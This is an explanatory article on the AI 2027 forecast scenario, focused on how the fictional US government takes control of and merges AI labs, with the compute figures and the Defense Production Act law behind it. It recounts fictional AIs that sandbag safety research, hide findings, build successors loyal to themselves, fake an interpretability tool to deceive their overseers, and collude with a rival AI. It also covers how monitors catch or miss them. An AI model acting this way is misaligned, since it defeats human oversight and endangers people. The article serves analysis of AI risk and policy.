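# How the AI 2027 scenario depicts the US government taking control of AI labs and merging them

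## What AI 2027 is and how its story reaches two endings

AI 2027 is a forecast of the near future of artificial intelligence, written as a story. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published it online on April 3, 2025. The story starts in mid-2025 with unreliable AI assistants that order takeout and moves, mostly month by month, to AI that far outperforms the best humans at every mental task. In October 2027, the story splits into two endings. In the Race ending, America's leading AI company keeps using an AI that its researchers suspect of working against them, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the Slowdown ending, the company shuts that AI down, the US government merges the country's leading AI labs, and humans stay in control.

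By the time the story splits into its two endings, the government already shares control of the company. How far readers can rely on that depiction depends on what kind of forecast AI 2027 is, and therefore on how its authors made it.

### How the authors wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former governance researcher at OpenAI. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he wrote a shorter forecast of the same kind, *What 2026 Looks Like*. He got a good deal wrong but correctly predicted export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Romeo Dean, who was finishing a degree at Harvard, specialized in forecasting AI chips. On the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the team credits those four with the content and the blogger Scott Alexander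 with rewriting it in an engaging style.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the one after it, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again, many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played simulations) and comments from over 100 people, according to the online edition, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*.

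The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises take 8 to 14 people about four hours. They open in the scenario's April 2027, just after a US company has built an AI that outdoes the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy. The team starts there because it regards that month as the last one that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". It expects major governments to consider extreme moves after that, and the exercises have ended very differently. In some, governments stay passive and the leading company ends up with the power. In others someone invades Taiwan, and a few reach a third world war. The merger of the labs comes in late 2027, well past the point where the team felt confident in its predictions, and the exercises did not reliably end with the government in charge.

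In *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) asked Lifland what the team meant by calling the story plausible. Lifland answered that the team tried to write down what it thought most likely on the big questions, including government involvement, and filled in smaller details knowing that each was improbable. He recalled odds of perhaps 10% or 20% for the exact goals their fictional AI develops.

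They also chose not to pick the most likely event at every step. If each month has a 3% chance of a very strange event, the chance of at least one over two years is about 52% (1 − 0.97²⁴), but a story that always follows the most likely path would include none. Lifland thought the team had, if anything, put in too few strange events. By his account, the team was much more confident that Washington would take a large role than that it would do so through the particular committee or law in the story.

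### Why there is a second ending

The Race ending came first, and it was the authors' best guess. They then went back to the branching point and wrote what they thought would most likely lead to humans keeping control instead. That makes the Slowdown ending, which contains the merger, a conditional forecast: if things turn out well from here, this is roughly how. (The authors recommend neither ending as a plan.)

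Lifland told Filan that the team wrote a second ending partly to see which decisions separated success from failure, and partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more certain of doom than they were. He said they also spent some time trying to write a happy ending that would still work if making the AI safe took longer than a slowdown of two or three months, but every version needed geopolitical assumptions that were too hard to believe.

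In the ending they did publish, the developers never get enough time to be confident that their new AI is safe, but it turns out to be. Filan asked whether humanity gets luckier in that ending than it should, and Lifland agreed. He therefore thinks the good outcome needed luck as well as the merger.

### The companies and the terms

AI 2027 calls the leading American AI developer OpenBrain, a fictional name used to avoid singling out a real company. OpenBrain's US rivals are three to nine months behind it. Its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent, stands in for firms such as DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba.

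Much of the story depends on compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI. In August 2027, US companies, including OpenBrain, have 70% of the world's AI-relevant compute, and China has 10%. OpenBrain has 20% of the world total, so its American rivals together have 50%, two and a half times its share.

OpenBrain trains each of its AIs to follow a Spec, a written document of goals and rules. OpenAI uses the same name for its real document, and Anthropic calls its version a constitution. OpenBrain can train an AI on the Spec, but it can't look inside the AI to check that the training worked. An AI is misaligned if it ends up with different goals from the ones its developers intended.

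The research multiplier measures how much AI speeds up the search for better algorithms. In early 2026 OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5, so the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI help as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. The figure takes everything into account, including the time experiments take to run. But it covers only algorithms, which AI 2027 assumes account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding compute, which AI does not yet speed up. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress only about 5.5 times as fast (the average of 10 and 1).

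A high multiplier does not keep producing progress forever. If human researchers would have hit hard limits after five to ten years, AIs with a multiplier of 100 would hit the same limits in 18 to 37 days.

### The plot up to September 2027

OpenBrain bets early on AI that is good at AI research, since each improvement helps to produce the next. The AI Futures Project gives these multipliers along the way:

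| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best AI | Research multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

In mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's compute, much of it from older or smuggled chips, and DeepCent trails OpenBrain by about six months. The Chinese leadership responds by merging the country's AI research around DeepCent, which takes about a year. It also prepares to steal OpenBrain's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI. Its spies expect to get only one chance, so the leadership has to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model.

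China waits until February 2027 to steal Agent-2. In AI 2027's account, an insider's credentials give access to about 25 servers, each leaks about 4% of the file containing the model's weights, and the operation takes less than two hours. The theft narrows OpenBrain's lead, but DeepCent is still two months behind in August. It has Agent-2 running and has improved it, but with half of OpenBrain's compute it moves at half the pace. Its AI research speed multiplier is 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25.

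Meanwhile, AI takes over the research at OpenBrain. Agent-3 can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Progress on algorithms becomes only four times faster, because coding is just one of the things that limit the pace of research. By June, most of the human staff can no longer contribute usefully, and some work around the clock just to follow what the AIs have done.

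Agent-4 arrives in September. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human thinking speed.

Agent-4 is also misaligned, which AI 2027 attributes to its training. That training mostly rewards success at hard tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but where nobody can check the answers, it can't distinguish honest claims from ones that only look honest. Similar training left Agent-3 eager to look good, but with no plan against OpenBrain. In the scenario, Agent-4 understands that its goals differ from OpenBrain's and plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the Spec. It also quietly does poor work on the small share of safety research that might expose it.

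Agent-3, which OpenBrain uses to monitor Agent-4, finds the first evidence against Agent-4. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some tasks in alignment, the work of making AI follow its intended goals. Noise should make an AI worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 was using part of its ability for sabotage and that the noise interfered. The second piece of evidence comes from probes, which read an AI's internal activity much as an EEG reads a brain. They show copies of Agent-4 dwelling on deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. But all the evidence is circumstantial. The probes are prone to false alarms, and nobody has caught Agent-4 in a plainly hostile act.

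OpenBrain's safety team wants to suspend Agent-4, return to Agent-3, and use it to design a more transparent successor, even if that successor is weaker. The argument against this is that DeepCent is two months behind, so a pause by OpenBrain alone could give China the lead. Agent-4 also already handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity and much of its daily operations.

In October the decision passes to the Oversight Committee, a joint body of company leaders and government officials. The AI Futures Project's summary notes that the committee's members stand to lose a lot of power if they slow their research down. The story leads to the Race ending if they carry on with Agent-4 and to the Slowdown ending if they pause it. In the Slowdown ending, the government uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on directing private industry, to merge the rival labs into OpenBrain.

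### Did the authors really expect this in 2027?

When AI 2027 was published, its team thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI of the kind it depicts, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. This can happen when much of a forecast's probability is spread thinly over many later years. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI in April 2025 as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031. Kokotajlo's had been 2027 for most of the time the team was writing the scenario. Alexander's launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, says they kept the dates because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and changing the story would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four out of five of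 the futures they considered.

At first, progress was slower than the scenario predicted. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved back to the end of 2030 and Lifland's to the start of 2035. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was roughly 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The forecasts then began to move earlier. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the team reported only a slight further change.

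The big revision came on November 10, 2026. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the speed-up five months ahead of the story. The 1.7 figure includes gains from compute, so it isn't the same as the research multiplier. Three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

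All the update's authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on its AIs alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In the story, it arrives in August 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

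They wrote the update quickly and warned that the modeling might contain errors, though they thought any errors were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Their main model, once adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027, while a simple extrapolation from how much AI helps the labs' staff gives mid-2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed AI 2027, accepted the direction of the change but not its full size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%.

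## How the government takes control and merges the labs

The merger in the Slowdown ending comes after nearly a year of smaller steps. In both endings, officials get a say in how OpenBrain runs. A single deal, which happens only in the Slowdown ending, gives OpenBrain most of its US rivals' compute and adds the rivals' executives to the group that governs OpenBrain.

### From customer to overseer

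In late 2026, the Department of Defense hires OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research, under a flexible kind of contract that avoids most of the usual purchasing rules. The AI Futures Project chose this kind of contract to be concrete, and isn't confident that a real partnership would use it. In February, May and October of 2027, officials tighten their hold on OpenBrain by adding to the contract or enforcing it, without needing a new law from Congress.

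By January 2027, about 50 officials know what Agent-2 can do, 15 of them in the White House. In February, partly out of self-interest, OpenBrain presents the model to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute. The executive branch is basically the only body that could still stop the company, since Congress and the courts are too slow and know too little. A friendly White House could also cut red tape, override state AI laws and perhaps slow OpenBrain's competitors.

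Officials care most about Agent-2's hacking ability. It is a little worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Someone suggests nationalizing OpenBrain, but other cabinet officials think that would be premature. A staffer drafts a memo giving the President options that range from business as usual to full nationalization. The tech industry leaders advising him warn that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs." He takes their advice and only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract.

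After China steals Agent-2, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. They are the government's first people inside the company. Their first priority is to prevent another theft, and they have no say over OpenBrain's research.

In May the contract requires anyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. Most employees get one quickly. Some non-Americans, people with suspect political views and AI safety sympathizers are sidelined or fired. The safety sympathizers are removed because they might become whistleblowers. The security measures only partly work. One spy keeps passing research secrets to Beijing, and a whistleblower comes forward in October. Some of the new rules also apply to OpenBrain's US rivals. In July the rivals ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but by then the President is on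 OpenBrain's side.

The merger first appears in August, as a contingency plan. OpenBrain's research multiplier has reached 25, and the White House now sees itself in an arms race. It tightens export controls on chips and wiretaps OpenBrain's employees, which exposes the last spy. If America loses its lead, the government could use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to take the datacenters of the trailing US companies and give them to OpenBrain. The Pentagon is to plan physical attacks on Chinese datacenters as a last resort. A smaller group of officials prepares for an AI going rogue, which they consider unlikely, and agrees with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system. The plan to pool American compute predates Agent-4 by a month, and its purpose is to beat China rather than to make AI safe.

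In October someone leaks the safety team's memo about Agent-4 to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. The White House was already nervous, and three worries now push it to act. The AI may be misaligned, a private company whose aims differ from those of the United States may be gaining too much power, and there are more ordinary concerns such as job losses.

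The government responds by expanding its contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee. The White House considers replacing the CEO with someone it trusts but backs off after intense protests from employees. At this point the government shares in managing OpenBrain but has not intervened in the other companies.

### The same committee votes both ways

The committee's first big decision is whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. Both sides make much the same arguments as they did inside the company. The worried researchers stress that years of progress are happening in weeks and that continuing to trust Agent-4 carries a serious risk of AI takeover. The CEO pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while research continues at almost full speed.

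The vote is 6–4 to carry on in the Race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the Slowdown ending. If the same ten people vote in both, the outcome changes because two of them vote differently.

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain edits the Spec and does some retraining. The warning signs go away, but Agent-4 remains misaligned. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, and OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November.

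The committee then gradually gives up its authority. Agent-5 can learn from the company's emails and chat messages, and it is better at office politics than any group of humans. It makes sure the committee sees reassuring evidence and never sees alarming evidence. For example, it builds a fake tool for inspecting an AI's thoughts, which is accurate in every test case but falsely reports that the AI's thoughts are harmless.

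Committee members need little persuading, because nothing bad has happened since they decided that things were probably fine, and China is close behind. Agent-5 offers to improve datacenters, develop profitable products, lobby the government and carry out untraceable cyberattacks on China. The committee is delighted and gives it more autonomy. It keeps the monitoring system, but Agent-5 largely designed that system, and the obsolete Agent-2 does most of the monitoring. By December, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 directly, and most people with access do so for hours a day. By mid-2028, humans almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations, though they still formally approve the major decisions.

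The AI Futures Project says none of this requires superhuman persuasion. It thinks the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. If that's right, the committee's failure has more to do with what its members already want to believe and their lack of any independent way to check.

In the Race ending, the government never uses its Defense Production Act (DPA) plan. The plan was meant for a situation in which the US lead over China was threatened, but the lead grows from two months to three. China offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while the US is winning, and he agrees.

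### How slowing down leads to a merger

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the memory bank its copies share. The half a million copies then have to message each other in English, which humans and weaker AIs can read. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. Only about ten people at the company had real experience with alignment, so this multiplies its expertise by five.

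The enlarged team takes frozen versions of Agent-4 from earlier weeks, isolates them, and asks each the same questions about its past research. The copies all claim that the work is too complicated for humans to understand, but they can't coordinate their stories and contradict each other under follow-up questions. Using a new lie detector trained on lies Agent-4 has already told, the researchers work out that Agent-4 had mostly solved how to read an AI's internal workings and was hiding the solution so that it could build a successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

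The replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English that people can follow. It is still misaligned, but any serious plotting would show up in its written reasoning. Research is slower as a result, because Safer-1 has a research multiplier of only 20, while Agent-4 had reached 70. OpenBrain has spent October training an AI less capable than the one it had in September, while DeepCent has kept going.

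The August plan was meant for this situation. In November the President negotiates with the heads of the other US labs, who want to keep their power and rate OpenBrain's safety record lower than OpenBrain does. They agree to support a soft nationalization in return for concessions, including a place in the project. The President then uses the DPA to effectively shut down the advanced AI projects of the top five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The August plan involved taking datacenters, but in November the executives agree to the sale, and much of their staff comes with them.

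The AI Futures Project's short summary of the story and the full text give different orders of events. In the summary, the outside researchers arrive "as part of this shakeup", meaning the merger. In the full text, the first several dozen arrive in October, the merger comes in November, and hundreds more join around December. The full text is more detailed, and its order matters for judging what the merger achieves, because OpenBrain catches Agent-4, shuts it down and builds Safer-1 before receiving any compute from its rivals. The merger gives OpenBrain the chance to do the rest of the safety work without falling behind China.

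### The compute sums

The merger changes the shares of the world's AI-relevant compute as follows. The figure for the rest of the world is simply what remains.

| Holder | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 20% | 50% |
| Other US holders | 50% | 20% |
| China | 10% | 10% |
| Rest of the world | 20% | 20% |

OpenBrain's share of compute rises 30 percentage points, from 20% to 50%. If the top five trailing companies supply all of the increase, they give up an average of 6 points each. The story credits DeepCent with all of China's 10%, so OpenBrain goes from having twice DeepCent's compute to five times as much. The US total stays at 70% because the merger creates no new chips.

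Twenty percent of the compute stays outside OpenBrain because the government can't easily pool it. Some of it is in small, scattered clusters, some runs critical applications, and some would be too hard to gather and secure to the necessary standard.

These percentages measure processing power, not the number of chips each side has. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the supplement behind the story's figures, converts all AI chips into equivalents of one model, Nvidia's H100. This makes different chips comparable, but a mix of older chips is harder to use than the total suggests. DeepCent has this problem in early 2027, when it has to link many lower-quality chips of different kinds. It uses the stolen Agent-2 to solve most of the problem within about a month.

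OpenBrain's starting 20% share of compute looks high by recent standards, though it includes compute from a large cloud provider that OpenBrain works with. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a best guess that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. That is under 25%, or about 8% each on average. On these numbers, merging the three labs would have produced a company with about half of the 50% share that OpenBrain has after its merger. Reaching 50% would have meant drawing heavily on the compute of companies such as Google and Meta, and Epoch AI guesses that even Google DeepMind uses slightly less than half of Google's total.

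### What the extra compute buys

Compute matters so much at this stage because research labor is no longer scarce. By September 2027, a shortage of compute for experiments limits OpenBrain's many copies of Agent-4. In earlier years, a company with fewer chips could compensate with brilliant researchers, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. By December 2027, AIs do all the research at both OpenBrain and DeepCent. Each company can run many AI researchers, so the one with more compute can test more of their ideas.

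Even so, the recovery takes a few months. By December the slowdown has erased OpenBrain's lead, and its AI and DeepCent's are about equally capable. In January OpenBrain finishes Safer-2, which is aligned and roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October. By February 2028 it has Safer-3, with a multiplier of 200, while DeepCent's best AI has a multiplier of 150.

The AI Futures Project credits OpenBrain's recovered lead to its "massive compute advantage". The lead is small for so much compute. OpenBrain has five times as much, but its multiplier is only a third higher. However, multipliers measure only the speed-up from AI, and a lab with more compute would run more experiments and train larger models even without AI help. So the real gap is probably wider than 200 to 150.

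US cyberattacks, and DeepCent's precautions against them, also slow DeepCent's work by about 25% in December and 40% in February. It's unclear whether the 150 already includes this slowdown. If it doesn't, DeepCent is effectively working at 90 (150 × 0.6), less than half of OpenBrain's figure. Some of the sabotage also depends on compute, because OpenBrain needs it to run the hundreds of thousands of AI agents that plan and carry out attacks. The effect of the merger alone is hard to isolate, especially since the story has no branch in which OpenBrain slows down and keeps only its original 20%.

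The new balance alarms China, which expects the US to build a lead that China can never close. China wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if they don't. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but agree on nothing. The US tightens export controls again and requires chips to carry tamper-resistant devices that track their location. In February, with the slowdown now over, the President consults the Oversight Committee and decides to race for a decisive advantage over China.

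### Who sits on the enlarged committee, and what rules bind it

The merger also changes who runs OpenBrain. The original committee had at least ten voting members, judging by its 6–4 vote. The new one has five to ten technology executives, from OpenBrain and the companies it has absorbed, and five to ten government officials, including the President. Either side could have a majority, or neither.

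A seat doesn't guarantee much influence. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, people who have thought less about superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at everything) leave the negotiations with titles and powers that will matter less within months.

Members realize that an aligned AI will obey somebody and that the Spec is vague about whom, though it seems to put OpenBrain's leadership at the top. A few members fantasize about taking over the world, and a small group could in principle try it by adding hidden instructions to the Spec. The AIs would then appear to serve everyone while working for that group. Nobody goes through with it, partly because the plotters don't trust each other and partly because Safer-1's readable reasoning would make such a loyalty hard to conceal.

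The committee then adopts several rules:

- Any change to the Spec needs sign-off from the full committee. (Whether that means a unanimous vote is left open.)
- Orders that the committee has formally approved outrank orders from individual project leaders, whose orders outrank everyone else's.
- AIs shouldn't help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. Without this rule, a CEO with authority over today's AI could simply tell it to make the next one loyal to him.
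- Every member can read the logs of all use of the AIs, and so can members' staff and AI assistants. The rule exempts consumers' conversations, but consumers don't have the most powerful models yet.

The shared logs are meant to stop any member from getting superhuman help in a plot against the others. In the 2028 election, they prevent members from secretly getting campaign advice for their favorite candidate. But all four rules protect members from one another and don't limit what the committee can do when its members agree. The public hardly knows the committee exists.

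### China merged its labs first

China starts merging its own AI companies in mid-2026, well over a year before the United States does. China's leader had long distrusted software companies, but he agrees to the merger when hawks in the Communist Party warn that the country is falling behind. At first the companies share only ideas, because they are busy finishing their existing work. By the end of the year they share model weights and divide tasks among their datacenters, so that one might train a new model while another produces data for it. The best researchers eventually move to a guarded site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The site also houses a huge new datacenter for DeepCent.

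The site holds 40% of China's AI-relevant compute in February 2027 and 60% in August, when DeepCent uses another 15% elsewhere. DeepCent does not use the remaining 25%, much as OpenBrain does not use 29% of America's compute (20 of its 70 percentage points of the world total). If DeepCent uses only 75% of China's compute, it has about 7.5% of the world total, and OpenBrain's advantage after the merger is closer to 7 to 1 than to 5 to 1.

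Both governments merge their labs when they fear losing the race. China's leadership orders its merger and takes about a year to carry it out, while the US government bargains with executives and has the compute within about a month. China's early start improves its security. When the US launches cyberattacks in retaliation for the theft of Agent-2, the Chinese site has already cut its external connections, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. But starting early can't make up for China's shortage of chips. Its share of world compute slips from 12% to 10% during the merger, and in November OpenBrain gains 30 percentage points of world compute, three times China's total share.

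## Whether the government could and would do this

The merger in the Slowdown ending requires one lab that is clearly worth merging the others into, a government willing to do it, and a law that permits the transfer. Rivals must also not fight it in court, and OpenBrain must be able to start using the compute within weeks. For the ending to turn out well, the Oversight Committee must then choose caution, and the safety work must succeed. Some of these assumptions look stronger than others, and the AI Futures Project has reconsidered a few.

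### A clear leader

AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's US rivals three to nine months behind. In July 2027, the rivals' newest models only approach the automated coder that OpenBrain had in January. This gap makes OpenBrain the obvious company to receive the others' compute.

In late 2026, the real companies look closer together than those in the scenario. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked a Google model first in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). Three weeks later, it ranked Google's next release third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). These rankings can't rule out a hidden lead, because labs can keep their best models to themselves, as OpenBrain does in the scenario.

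The AI Futures Project wrote a second scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), because several companies were already competing for the lead at the start of the year. In it, OpenBrain's two rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only one month behind.

The government gets involved earlier than in AI 2027. A NeuroMorph AI removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. Congress then requires the companies to hand over their most advanced models for national security testing. In October 2027, after the Agent-4 memo leaks, NeuroMorph voluntarily merges into Elaris, and its shareholders get 40% of the combined company. The President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's AI to test each other for misalignment. The results are ambiguous, but officials conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and the White House has it shut down.

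By November China is ahead, and the President decides to pool American compute. He chooses to merge OpenBrain into Elaris, rather than the reverse, because Elaris's AI looks more trustworthy, and he uses the Defense Production Act (DPA) to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris. The merger therefore still happens when the race is close, but the company that was ahead no longer absorbs the other.

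The outcome is worse for humanity than in the Slowdown ending. Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and has formed an alliance with China's leading AI. Agent-4 spreads to more than a dozen countries, and the two AIs build up enough weapons to bargain with. The story ends with a treaty that shuts down about 90% of the world's AI compute for a few months. A secret side deal gives the two misaligned AIs three quarters of outer space.

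The close race only partly explains this. The scenario also assumes that Agent-4 fights back, that alignment is slightly easier, that the government is somewhat more competent, and that AI persuasion matters more. Its author thinks a close race makes companies more afraid to slow down, but also leads them to release powerful models sooner, which alerts the public. The author also thinks that having more labs raises the chance that at least one builds an aligned AI.

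A close race in 2026 might not stay close. OpenBrain reaches a research multiplier of 25 in August 2027, which means it makes about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress in a month. A lab that automated its research a month before the others could be far ahead of them for a while, even if they followed the same path.

### Officials who act

In AI 2027, officials change their minds gradually. AI keeps advancing faster than they expected, and the President, who is used to people flattering him and later betraying him, starts to wonder whether the AIs are doing the same. After the leak, 20% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem. The AI Futures Project says the committee votes to slow down because of public pressure and its members' own fear of misalignment.

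Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in a 2025 interview that he had read AI 2027. When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The same worry decides the vote in the Race ending, so it isn't enough for officials to understand the danger.

Two federal initiatives in 2026 fell well short of a merger. A June executive order on early access to AI models left participation voluntary. The government also held talks about equity stakes, which would make it a part-owner but wouldn't move compute from one company to another.

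Kokotajlo responds to the complaint that real officials aren't this capable by saying that AI 2027 depicts an incompetent government captured by corporate lobbyists, and that a competent one would behave differently. The merger itself doesn't require much wisdom, since a government could want it simply to beat China, without worrying about misalignment. Slowing down first and then merging the labs to make up for the lost time takes more insight.

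### What the Defense Production Act allows

In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (February 2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains how the powers in Title I of the DPA might apply to an AI company. The mildest, as he describes it, lets the president move defense orders to the front of a company's queue. Agencies use it regularly, including for software. AI 2027 assumes the government uses this power from the start, since OpenBrain's first defense contract carries a DX rating, the highest priority available. But priority only gets an order filled sooner, so it doesn't give OpenBrain the chips that a rival already owns.

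Two other powers go further. The president can require companies to accept contracts and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he considers necessary for national defense. A datacenter is plausibly a facility, so allocation seems the best legal basis for the scenario's sale. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. However, Rozenshtein cites the former military appeals judge James Baker, who found that the government has barely used it since Korea. It is unclear how much the courts would allow.

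The DPA no longer lets the government requisition property. Title II of the 1950 law did, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. This is a problem for the White House's August plan to take the trailing companies' datacenters. A sale like the one in November is easier to defend, especially if the sellers agree to it.

If the companies don't agree, they have several arguments. Baker thinks the DPA doesn't clearly allow the government to demand something that a company doesn't normally supply, although some agencies have claimed that it does. Federal rules let companies refuse a priority order for "a service not performed", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A cloud provider that already rents out computing power would find this exception harder to use than a lab that keeps its chips for itself. Either could still use it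 against an order to sell its datacenters to a competitor, since neither normally does that.

Courts are also skeptical when the executive branch claims vast powers from ambiguous wording. The Supreme Court recently used that principle, known as the major questions doctrine, to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. An order that effectively closed five companies' advanced AI projects would invite the same objection. The government could reply that Congress wrote the DPA to let the government direct private industry, and that the allocation clause is extremely broad. Rozenshtein thought its breadth arguably favored the government in a dispute over access to an AI model, but a forced sale of most of a company's compute is a much bigger demand.

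The DPA does at least apply to AI. President Biden used the information-gathering powers in Title VII to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests. His executive order is no longer in force, and Republicans called even those reporting requirements overreach.

Refusing a DPA order can bring criminal penalties, so a company would probably comply under protest and immediately ask a court to block the order, which courts can sometimes do within days. With DeepCent catching up in November, a delay of a few weeks could defeat the purpose of the merger even if the government eventually won.

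The Defense Production Act (DPA) could also lapse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), Congress extended it in December 2025, but only until September 30, 2026. It had lapsed in October and November 2025. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, also from the Congressional Research Service, describes a bill that would extend it for five more years. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposed amendment that would have limited how long presidents could use certain DPA powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The limit was one year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days.

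The administration was still relying on the DPA after September. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reported a plan to use DPA funding to raise gasoline and diesel production. But funding refineries is different from compelling companies to sell, so the plan doesn't show that the powers needed for a merger are still in force. If they have lapsed, a president in the scenario's position would first have to ask Congress for them, and in the story Congress is hostile to OpenBrain.

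Presidents tend to stretch the Defense Production Act. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that both parties have turned the law into a general tool for intervening in the economy by expanding what counts as national defense. A president who saw AI as an arms race with China would hardly need to stretch that definition.

### Would the companies agree?

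The AI Futures Project doesn't expect the government to win a court fight over the labs. In a footnote to the August plan, AI 2027 acknowledges that resistance from the CEOs would be "a huge political and legal nightmare", but suggests that the government could win them over by bringing them into the project. A second footnote says the November deal works because the CEOs cooperate by not suing and by accepting token payments instead of holding out for enormous sums.

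Probably the best argument that the merger could happen is that the limits of the allocation power hardly matter if everyone with standing to sue agrees. The DPA might still help as a threat. Baker points out that the government's potential authority can give it enough leverage to get a result without invoking the law.

But shareholders, unlike the CEOs, wouldn't get seats on the Oversight Committee, and they would have good reason to sue over token payments. The voluntary merger in the 2026 scenario is more generous, since NeuroMorph's shareholders receive a large stake in Elaris. The President then sells OpenBrain's compute, and the scenario describes no bargain with OpenBrain, so it relies more heavily on the DPA than AI 2027 does.

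The government put a real AI company under this kind of pressure in February 2026. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to allow the military unrestricted use of the company's AI model, Claude. Anthropic was willing to adapt its policies, but not to permit mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that fire without human involvement. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic adapt the model to the military's needs, or to declare the company a "supply chain risk", which would force many defense contractors to certify that they didn't use Claude in their workflows.

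By Friday, the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat. The legal publication Lawfare reported that Hegseth had instead chosen the supply-chain designation, with a six-month transition during which Anthropic would keep serving the military. Anthropic said it would challenge any such designation in court.

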